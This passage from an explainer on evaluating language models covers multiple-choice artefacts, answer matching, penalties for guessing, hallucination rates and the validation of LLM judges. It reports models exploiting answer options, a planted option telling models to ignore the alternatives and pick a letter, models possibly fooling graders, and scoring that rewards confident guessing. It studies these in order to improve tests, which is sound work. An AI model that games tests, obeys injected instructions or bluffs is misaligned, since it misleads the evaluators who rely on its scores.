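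Some of the remaining gain comes from working backwards. A model that has to solve x³ + x = 130 can try each listed number until it reaches 5, which is easier than finding 5 unaided. It can also work out a wrong answer and then choose the option closest to it. Raman and colleagues saw this in about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

These habits also make wrong answers harder to interpret. A summary of the ICML 2026 version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to its actual mistake. Test writers often design each wrong option to match a particular error. For example, if the correct answer is 24, the option 12 might match the error of forgetting to double. A model that reaches 14 through an unrelated slip might choose 12 because it is the closest option, and the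 evaluator would then diagnose the wrong error. With a free-text answer, the evaluator would see the 14 and avoid this misdiagnosis.

In another test, Raman and colleagues replaced one option with a statement that no other option was correct. The statement was true in a quarter of the four-option questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs chose the statement only 58% of the time when it was true.

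Whether models reason before or after seeing the options makes a large difference to how well multiple-choice scores reflect free-text performance. The scores remained a good guide when models reasoned first, then saw the options and had to reply with a single letter. Reasoning models are harder to test this way, because most of them start reasoning again once the options appear.

### Clues in the options themselves

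Raman and colleagues also hid the questions and showed models only the options. Most models beat random guessing, and Qwen3 32B beat it by 13 points. The weakest reasoning model did better on this test than the strongest model without reasoning.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a model could learn to extract from the options. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items:

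| Benchmark | Subject | Random guessing | Trained model, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | How a passage continues | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, intended to remove problems of this kind. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and even higher on GoldenSwag.

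These results show that the options contain usable clues, but not how heavily ordinary models rely on them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the answer options. A model that is also given the question may not need the clues.

Benchmark designers often respond to high scores by adding harder wrong options, but these can introduce new clues. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options that raised the number of options per question from four to ten. These may differ in style from the correct answer, which a person usually wrote. Raman and colleagues found that most models could infer less about the correct answer from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. However, reasoning models inferred more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's.

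Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measured how much the answer options alone influence a model's choice when it can also see the question. They scored every option with the question and again with the question left blank, then calculated how much of the score gap between the model's two leading options already existed without the question. They called an answer "choice sensitive" if that part of the gap was larger than the part the question added. About 20% to 40% of answers were choice sensitive when the prompt listed the options. The share was about 50% to 60% when the prompt did not list them and the researchers compared the probability of each option as a continuation.

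A choice-sensitive answer can still be correct. On MMLU with lettered options, 23.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were choice-sensitive. About 60% of those were correct, compared with 70% of its other answers. The model often favoured the right option before it was given the question.

Models also chose some options for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option with the words "Hello, everyone." When they compared the options as continuations of HellaSwag passages, Llama 3.1 8B favoured this option 93% of the time, because short, common phrases have a high probability almost anywhere. For MMLU questions with lettered options, they instead used a sentence telling the model to ignore the alternatives and pick a particular letter. That option received 27% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 11.5 points.

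Their proposed correction scores each option x by how much the question raises its probability, relative to the largest possible increase:

NPSQ = [ln P(x with question) − ln P(x without question)] / [−ln P(x without question)]

Suppose the question raises the model's probability for option A from 50% to 60% and for option B from 10% to 35%. A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.54, so the corrected answer is B even though the model still gives A the higher probability. The correction reduced the effect of the irrelevant options. Under the new score, "Hello, everyone." received almost no answers, and the instruction to pick a letter received 10% of answers on MMLU.

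The correction is useful for studying where an answer came from, but an evaluator should hesitate to report the corrected answer as the model's own. It can differ from the option to which the model gave the highest probability, and some of the preference the correction removes may reflect real knowledge. The correction also requires token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Cho and colleagues tested older models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

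### Answer matching

A more direct remedy is to remove the options, but a program that looks for an exact phrase would then miss many correct replies. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, which uses a second language model to compare the reply with a known answer:

1. Select questions that make sense without their options and have only one correct answer.
2. Give the model the question alone and let it reply in free text.
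3. Give a grading model the question, the reply and the correct answer, and ask whether the reply matches that answer.
4. Have people grade a sample of replies and compare their grades with the grading model's.

The grading model doesn't need to solve the problem itself, which is why a small model can do the job. (Models that grade without a correct answer to compare against agreed with people much less well.)

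Chandak and colleagues first tested this on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can reliably check free-text answers. They graded Qwen2.5 7B in several ways and used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with the program on individual questions. Scott's π corrects for chance agreement, much as Cohen's kappa does, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Scott's π |
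|---|---|
| Choosing among all the options | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Comparing the options' probabilities as continuations | 0.07 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |

In 85% of its disagreements with the program, ordinary multiple choice credited the model with solving a problem it could not solve in free text. Judging the options separately produced a total score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its low π shows that it often credited the model on the wrong questions. Two methods can therefore give similar overall scores while disagreeing about which questions the model can answer.

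For questions with answers in words, Chandak and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. People, often using web searches and calculators, graded 800 replies from four leading models. The larger grading models agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. However, people and models compared the replies with the same answer key, so their agreement would not expose a mistake in the key.

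Removing the options also changed which models looked best. On the selected MMLU-Pro questions, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably in the rankings. Several of OpenAI's GPT models rose, perhaps because OpenAI had optimised them for chat. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models, and the best model reached 60%. This supports Raman and colleagues' finding of a large gap. It also makes it less likely that the gap arises only because a strict grading program rejects correct free-text answers for their form, since a good grading model should accept them.

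Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice. Models wrote longer replies when they were given options, often solving the problem first and then checking each option. The shorter replies under answer matching saved roughly enough money to cover the cost of the grading model, or more.

Selecting suitable questions for this method removed more than half of the originals and raised the share of science and mathematics. The new score and the published multiple-choice score therefore cover different sets of questions, and a fair comparison requires testing both formats on the selected set.

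Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could deceive the grader with a vague reply or a list of several answers. For example, if the answer key for the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 contains only Arthur Meighen, the grading model has to decide whether to accept "Robert Borden or Arthur Meighen". Accepting every such reply would reward models for listing possibilities, but rejecting this one would penalise a model for naming both men who held office that year. Written rules for partial and multiple answers would help, as would an answer key that includes every acceptable reply.

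### Why a guess pays

Answer matching still grades a reply as right or wrong, so it keeps the incentive to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses that incentive. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, the expected score for answering equals the model's confidence that its best answer is correct, while "I don't know" scores zero. Answering is therefore better whenever that confidence is above zero, even if the model is almost certainly wrong.

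Penalising wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. Abstention still scores zero, and the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that wants the highest score should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model with 60% confidence can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. The table gives the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence:

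| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 30% confident | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues' paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

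One proposal is to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. A model that doesn't know the penalty for a wrong answer can't tell whether 60% confidence is enough, and developers would disagree about which hidden penalty was fair. An evaluator can also ask the same questions at several stated thresholds. As the threshold rises, a model that follows it well should abstain more, and its remaining answers should be correct more often.

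*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that stating a penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. A low score on a test with penalties can therefore come from poor knowledge, poor judgement of confidence, or failure to act on the instructions. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately helps to distinguish these causes.

Kalai and colleagues argue more broadly that right-or-wrong benchmarks help keep models guessing, because developers want high scores and train and select models accordingly. The arithmetic is sound and the claim about developers is plausible, but they don't test whether new scoring rules would make models guess less. They also trace some errors to an earlier stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model trained only to predict text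 will invent answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, rates replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fairly good reply with invented facts. The nine include some benchmarks without answer options, so a benchmark can reward guessing even when it isn't multiple choice. SWE-bench, for example, checks whether a model's changes to a program pass a set of tests.

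### What AA-Omniscience counts

Since then, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, has adopted a penalty in AA-Omniscience, its prominent benchmark of factual knowledge in many fields. The benchmark's main index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means that a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. An error therefore cancels a correct answer, as it does at t = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. But AA-Omniscience is a separate test, and Kalai and colleagues argued that adding such tests would achieve little unless mainstream benchmarks also changed their scoring.

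Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

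The 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 59% of the test. It means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so they don't appear in the rate at all. These invented results for 100 questions show how the figures can diverge:

| Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
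| 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 4 |

The models in the second and third rows make the same number of errors, but the more knowledgeable one has twice the hallucination rate because it answers more questions correctly and so declines fewer. The model in the last row has a very low rate but knows very little. In one 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

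The same ranking shows that a model can do well on the index while guessing often. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index score of 43, one point behind the leader. If the index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, the model was wrong on about 24% of questions. It answered 33% incorrectly or not at all, so its hallucination rate would be about 73% (24 out of 33).

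A model with good judgement can also have a high hallucination rate. A model that is 60% confident on every question, and right 60% of the time, should answer all of them under a penalty of 1. It would then produce the first row of the table, with a hallucination rate of 100%. Abstaining more often would lower its expected index.

The word "guess" can also be misleading, because the rate doesn't measure how confident the model was. A firmly held misconception counts the same as an answer chosen at random. To find out how many errors hid uncertainty, an evaluator would have to ask the model for probabilities as well, or repeat the questions and see whether the wrong answers changed.

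### Whether free text makes abstention easier

A model answering in free text can abstain, but it may still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

Each reply looks like a confident statement of fact, but together they suggest that the model had little idea of the answer. The example shows that removing the options and inviting abstention may not be enough, though it involves only one question and an older model, so it can't establish how often this happens.

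To compare multiple-choice and free-text formats fairly, an evaluator should allow "I don't know" in both, with the same penalty. Otherwise, the model could abstain more often in free text only because the multiple-choice version didn't permit it. Including questions that the model can answer would show whether one format makes it decline more often even when it knows the answer.

### Repairing multiple choice

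Balepur and colleagues criticise the way evaluators use multiple choice, but they don't want to abandon it. The format takes little effort to grade objectively, and it suits tests of reading comprehension and of whether a model can recognise a correct fact. Some real tasks, such as ranking search results or comparing two drafts, also involve choosing from a list, so the ability to compare given options is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

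They argue that many of the format's faults come from poorly made tests and that education researchers have already developed remedies. Rubrics for writing exam questions can catch ambiguous wording, missing information and wrong options that are actually correct. Regularly replacing the questions reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers in training, much as teachers rewrite exams to prevent cheating. Comparing a model's score on the full questions with its score when it sees only the options can reveal clues to the answers that the question writers missed.

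Several scoring methods would also preserve more of a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model has ruled out options C and D but can't decide between A and B:

| Scoring method | What the model can express | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | One letter | Full marks or nothing, with equal chances |
| Negative marking | One letter or an abstention | A wrong answer costs points, so the choice to answer depends on confidence |
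| Elimination scoring | C and D are wrong | Credit for partial knowledge |
| Probability scoring | 50% for A and 50% for B | Depends on the probability given to the correct option |

For a question with k options, deducting 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer makes blind guessing worth zero on average. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point. The model in the example could still expect 0.5 − 0.5/3, or about 0.33 points, from picking A or B, so it is still rewarded for ruling out the other two. This penalty is milder than those at Kalai and colleagues' higher thresholds, and it suits an evaluator who wants to remove the benefit of blind guessing without discouraging informed answers.

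Balepur and colleagues also recommend item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates a test taker's ability together with the properties of each question. A common version is:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test takers, and c is the chance that someone with very low ability gets it right. If a four-option question has a c well above 0.25, its options may reveal the answer. If a is close to zero or negative, strong models do no better than weak ones, which may mean the question is ambiguous or the key is wrong. Evaluators can then remove or rewrite those questions. These estimates require results from many models, and models with similar training may share the same mistakes, so a person should still inspect the flagged questions.

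Even Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer matching, because a model that scores highly only when another model grades its replies may have learned to fool the grader.

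## How one-label ratings affect tests that use a model as judge

Answer matching works because the grading model can compare each reply with a known answer. There is no answer key for whether a reply is helpful, a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. Developers who need to rate these qualities in thousands of outputs often use a language model instead of people, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge receives an output, usually with the request that produced it and a list of criteria, and returns a label or a score. Many evaluators ask for only one label per output, both from the judge and from each person whose ratings they use to check it.

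### How evaluators validate a judge

To validate a judge, an evaluator has several people rate a small sample of outputs. The evaluator then typically treats the majority rating of each output as correct and counts how often the judge gives the same rating. If there are several candidate models, the evaluator chooses the one that agrees most with the human ratings.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. They criticise simple counts of agreement because, unlike Cohen's kappa, these don't correct for chance and so overstate how well judges distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

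A correction for chance doesn't help when an item has more than one reasonable rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise when context is missing. For example, "You're unbelievable" may be praise or an insult, depending on the conversation. The criterion may also be vague, as when a summary rounds 4.6% to "about 5%" and the instructions don't define "accurate". A rater who finds two labels reasonable still has to pick one, so the evaluator never learns that the rater would have accepted the other.

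### How response sets turn into single labels

Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choices with response sets, which an evaluator collects by asking raters for every option that could reasonably apply. They relate the two as follows:

O = Fθ

Here θ is the share of raters who hold each response set, and O is the share who give each single label. F is a table of probabilities that describes how raters with a given response set choose when they may pick only one option. For a judge, the shares come from repeated runs instead of different people. With only "yes" and "no" as options, the equation becomes:

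O(yes) = θ(yes only) + f × θ(both)

O(no) = θ(no only) + (1 − f) × θ(both)

The number f is the probability that a rater who accepts both answers says "yes" when forced.

Suppose the question is whether a summary is accurate. People and Judge 1 have identical response sets, but they choose differently when they accept both "yes" and "no". People then say "yes" 90% of the time, perhaps to give the writer the benefit of the doubt, while Judge 1 says "yes" 10% of the time. Judge 2 never accepts both answers.

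| | Yes only | No only | Both | "Yes" when forced | "No" when forced | Accepts "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 66% | 34% | 70% |
| Judge 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 34% | 66% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 66% | 34% | 0% | 66% | 34% | 34% |

Judge 1 agrees completely with people about which answers are reasonable, but its majority forced answer is "no" and theirs is "yes". Judge 2 matches people's forced answers exactly, so an evaluator who compared only those would choose it. Suppose the judge will be used in a filter that should withhold any summary that more than half of raters could reasonably call inaccurate. People accept "no" 70% of the time, so the filter should withhold this summary. It would withhold the summary if it used Judge 1's response sets, but release it if it used Judge 2's.

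Collecting more forced answers would not reveal the mistake. Even if the evaluator knew that f was 90% for people, a "yes" share of 66% would fit any share of "both" between 0% and 73%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers determine the response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning that each possible response set has its own option. The evaluator can fully specify a yes-or-no task by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the example, people and Judge 1 would then choose "maybe" 40% of the time, and Judge 2 would never choose it. The instruction gives "maybe" a single meaning, whereas raters could also use a neutral option to avoid the subject.

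### What choosing the wrong judge costs

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The tasks included judging the toxicity of comments, the fluency and factual consistency of summaries, and whether one sentence follows from another. The models rated each item ten times in each format. For each common measure of agreement with people, Guerdan and colleagues picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it did two practical jobs.

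One job was filtering, which means deciding whether to allow or suppress an item. An item counts as positive, for example as toxic, if the share of raters who include that label in their response sets reaches a threshold τ. The judge's score is how often its decisions match people's. The other job was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are toxic. The error is the difference between the judge's estimate and the estimate from people's response sets.

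The study's headline result is that judges selected by forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse on these jobs than judges selected with response sets. In one case, the judge that ranked first on a forced-choice measure misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best available judge did. In another example, from the notes published with the study's code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

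On one of the sentence tasks, however, the judge with the best Cohen's kappa was also the best at estimating how common the property was. The results also depended on how often a rater who gave the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Until that rate reached about 20% to 30%, comparing the full distribution of people's forced answers with the judge's worked nearly as well as using response sets. Measures based on majority labels did worse even at low rates.

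The experiment's main weakness is that nobody had collected people's response sets for these tasks. The datasets contained only forced human ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed different rates at which people would have accepted a second label, using the range they had measured in the judges. On summary fluency, the judges' rates ran from about 10% to 53%, so the judges resolved ties differently from one another. But an evaluator has to measure whether people's rates on a particular task are high enough to cause losses near 31%.

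### Collecting a small number of response sets

That measurement can be fairly cheap. An evaluator who already has forced ratings does not need to collect them all again, because about 100 ratings in both formats may be enough:

1. Take a varied sample of items and ask people for both their single best label and every label they consider reasonable.
2. For each forced label, calculate how often the rater also accepted each of the others.
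3. Apply those rates to the remaining forced ratings to estimate how often people would accept each label.
4. Ask each candidate judge for all reasonable labels, several times per item.
5. Choose the judge with the smallest mean squared error, which comes from squaring the difference between the judge's and people's acceptance rates for each label.

In the illustration, 36 of every 66 people who said "yes" (about 55%) also accepted "no". Adding 55% of the "yes" group to the 34% who said "no" recovers the 70% who accepted "no". The squared differences then add up to zero for Judge 1 and 0.13 for Judge 2, which reverses the ranking produced by the forced answers.

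In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, judges selected using this estimate were almost as good as those selected with full knowledge of how response sets related to forced choices. The estimate assumes that the rates are the same for every item, so it could be inaccurate if people accept two labels far more often for some kinds of item than others. A sample of 100 is also small. If 66 of its ratings were "yes", the 55% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which would move the recovered 70% by about 8 points in either direction.

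If collecting even 100 extra ratings is impossible, the evaluator can assume several rates and check whether the same judge wins each time. The study's code notes recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence as a last resort. This measure compares the full split of people's answers with the judge's, so it keeps minority ratings that a majority vote discards. It would still favour Judge 2 in the illustration, because the forced splits don't record the other answers that raters considered reasonable.

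### Judges that disagree with themselves

So far we have treated the share of runs in which a judge gives each label as stable, so an evaluator could estimate it from enough runs. But many evaluators run a judge only once per output, and the result can depend on which run they got.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had judges rate the same outputs repeatedly and found the ratings inconsistent, and in the worst case almost arbitrary. They measured agreement between three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

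If each judgement had two possible outcomes, very different judges could produce that 61.3%. One might choose its preferred outcome 85% of the time on every item, while another might always repeat its rating on 48% of items and choose either outcome with equal probability on the rest. Reporting which items the disagreements fall on helps distinguish between such judges.

Consistency also varied with the task. Qwen 3 came close to 0.8 on a test of whether summaries are faithful to their sources. On a separate set of summaries, self-agreement for Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 was high on coherence and factual consistency but very low on fluency. This may be because most of the summaries were fluent, as statistics that correct for chance can be low when nearly all ratings are the same. Increasing the number of runs from three to five on the faithfulness test did not significantly change alpha. More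 runs give a better estimate of how inconsistent a judge is, but they don't make its individual ratings more consistent.

Response sets can help explain these changes. Suppose a judge answers "yes" in half of its runs and "no" in the other half. If its response set contains both answers every time, its assessment is stable and only the tie-break is random. If the response set alternates between "yes" only and "no" only, its assessment of which answers are reasonable changes between runs. The forced answers look the same in both cases, but clearer instructions for resolving ties would fix only the first.

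A consistent judge may still be a poor one. Judge 1 would look more consistent if it answered "no" whenever it accepted both answers, but its forced answers would be even further from people's. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which uses two small open models to score replies from 0 to 100, measures agreement between runs separately from agreement with people. *LLMs Judging LLMs* makes a related criticism of evaluations that have no human ratings. These evaluations usually account for random variation in the scores but not for doubt about how good the judge is. Ignoring that doubt would be justified if judges were perfectly accurate. Running Judge 1 a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of its 34% but would not bring that figure closer to people's 66%.

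### Using the judge's probabilities over scores

Many judges give a score, such as 1 to 5, instead of a yes or no. Companies' automated systems often rely on these scores, but Lau (2026) notes in *Same Input, Different Scores* that researchers know far less about their consistency than about judges' accuracy and bias. Evaluators commonly use greedy decoding, which makes the score repeatable but discards the probabilities of the other scores.

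Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, propose using those probabilities to calculate a mean:

mean score = Σ s × P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability the judge assigns to score s. They found that the mean consistently outperformed the likeliest score. These invented probabilities show what each summary preserves:

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score | Mean |
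|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 5 | 4.05 |
| Y | 40% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 45% | 5 | 3.00 |
| Z | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 3.00 |

The mean separates X from Y, but it gives Y and Z the same score, even though the judge puts all its probability on a middle rating for Z and splits it between the lowest and highest ratings for Y. Y may be a reply that can be read in two ways, such as a sarcastic answer to a sarcastic question. The mean is probably enough for ranking replies, but the evaluator also needs the spread to decide which replies a person should review.

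The probabilities are useful only if they reflect the judge's uncertainty. Welch and colleagues found that written reasoning can hide that uncertainty, so a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring might put nearly all the probability on one score in one run and on a different score in the next. Averaging scores over several runs avoids this problem and also works for models whose token probabilities are not public. But three runs may be too few. For reply Y, the average of three sampled scores would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it could easily be 2 or 4.

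### Objections to collecting response sets

Response sets take more work to use in some tasks. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, and few validation samples have enough raters to estimate how common each one is. For the summary tasks, Guerdan and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping the ratings into two categories, with 4 and 5 counting as positive. Their method does not cover continuous scores such as 0 to 100. They suggest, without having measured it, that raters with simple labels may find it easier to tick both than to choose one, but that raters with many options would probably need longer. Judge models need extra calls only if the evaluator wants both formats.

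Response sets might also reward indecision, depending on the measure. A judge that ticked every option would score perfectly on a measure that checked only for missing labels, because it would never miss one that people considered reasonable. Mean squared error penalises this judge where people clearly favour one answer. If everyone accepts "yes" and nobody accepts "no", ticking both produces the largest possible error on "no".

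Human raters could also tick every option to save effort, much as Krosnick thought survey respondents used "don't know". Guerdan and colleagues reply that even hasty response sets give a sound ranking of judges, because the raters' errors affect every judge's score. Their simulations support this, but the simulated judges differed from people in ways unrelated to the raters' errors. If lazy raters tick "both" too often, a judge that does the same would gain an unfair advantage. Including some items with a single obvious answer would expose the habit in raters and judges alike.

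The most practical objection to response sets is that many systems need one decision. A filter, for example, has to release a summary or withhold it. Response sets allow for this because the evaluator sets a threshold τ, and so has to state how cautious the filter should be. If 70% of raters accept "no", the filter would withhold the summary at a threshold of 50% and release it at 80%. A majority vote on forced answers also produces a decision, but the level of caution then depends on each rater's habits.

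If the finished system will ask the judge for a single label, though, the gap between 66% and 34% is more than an elicitation artefact of the validation, because the judge can be expected to reject far more summaries than people would. An evaluator who looked only at response sets would miss this. The remedy is to give people and the judge the same rule for ties. If the rule were to answer "yes" whenever "yes" was reasonable, and both followed it, people and Judge 1 would each say "yes" 70% of the time.

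## Running a check across formats and deciding whether a result stands

The best judge for a filter depends on what the filter has to do, and a benchmark score likewise has to suit the claim that someone wants to base on it. An evaluator who suspects that the response format affected a score can combine the tests described so far into one procedure:

1. Write down the claim, such as "model A answers more medical questions correctly than model B" or "this agent asks before it deletes files".
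2. Choose at least two formats, including the one closest to how people or software will use the model.
3. Keep the question and its facts the same in every format, and change only what the format requires.
4. Rotate the order of any listed options.
5. Run every version several times.
6. Fix the coding rules and the main comparison before collecting any results.
7. Report the score in each format, together with the format spread, which is the difference between the model's highest and lowest score.

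Some spread between the highest and lowest scores is inevitable, even across five runs of a test in a single format. If chance alone gave those scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the spread would average about 4.7 points. Repeating the original format shows how much of the spread across formats could be due to chance. Adding formats also tends to widen the spread, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formats.

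### What the score is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for it. The tasks should cover the important parts of the quality, and the scores should relate to performance in real settings. Scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of different qualities (discriminant validity).

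A check across formats mainly tests convergent validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several measurements of the same quality should share a common signal, though each has its own errors. If a model's score depends heavily on whether it selects an option or writes a sentence, part of that score reflects the format.

A result needs more than agreement between formats to stand. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is meant to measure. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives an extreme example. Each scenario shows the model an instruction given to an AI agent and a proposed action, and the model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that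 chose a response by looking for certain words. The rule matched the majority label of three human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, beating eight of the ten models tested.

The rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one relevant feature, such as whether the user could undo a deletion. Its format spread would be zero because its decisions depend only on the scenario, which is the same in every format.

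A benchmark can also measure a different quality from the one in its description. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analysed the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Scores on BBQ, a social-bias test, were much more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore be partly due to a model's trouble following the text, which could affect its score in every format.

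### Ten models in five formats

Pochampally also ran the most direct test of how format affects such judgements. Ten models answered 48 of the scenarios in five formats, with five runs of each. The formats were the original menu of four responses, the same menu with the order of responses balanced, a shorter wording, a policy-style wording, and an open-ended question without labels. The table shows the largest change in each model's act rate, the share of its answers in which it chose to act. The consistency figures come from the original menu and cover all 156 scenarios in the benchmark.

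| Model | Scenarios with the same answer in all five runs | Largest change in act rate | Format responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.6% | 4.2 points | Policy style |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 11.7 | Policy style |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.0% | 17.1 | Policy style |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 8.3 | Policy style |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.6% | 30.0 | Policy style |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.1% | 8.3 | Policy style |
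| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 23.8 | Open-ended |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 47.5 | Policy style |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.0% | 52.5 | Policy style |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 52.6% | 17.5 | Open-ended |

Each model gave 240 answers per format, so 4.2 points is a net change of 10 answers and 52.5 points is a net change of 126. Pochampally measured these changes from the original menu. If a model acted more often in one format than it did with the original menu, and less often in another, its format spread would be larger than the figure in the table, possibly up to twice as large.

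Models that answered a repeated question more consistently tended to change less between formats, with a rank correlation of −0.733. Inconsistent answers are therefore a useful warning sign, but ten models are too few for a reliable rule, and there were clear exceptions. GPT-5.6 Terra was fairly consistent between runs but still moved by 30 points between formats, so repeating a question in one format can't replace testing others.

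Balancing the order of the options brought every model closer to the annotators' votes, as measured by the Brier score, and gave the best match of the five formats for nine of the ten models. Part of that improvement could be automatic, because balancing can lower the error even of a model that shows no judgement. Suppose two annotators vote "act" and one votes "ask", while a model always picks whichever option comes first. Its squared error is 0.22 in one order and 0.89 in the other. If the evaluator averages the model's answers across the two orders, the model appears evenly split and its error falls to 0.06.

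The share of answers that match the majority label does not have this flaw. Combining orders averages their separate results, so the share can rise only if the original order did worse than the others on average. It rose for eight models, stayed the same for one and fell by 2.7 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. So the original order does seem to have led most models away from the annotators' view.

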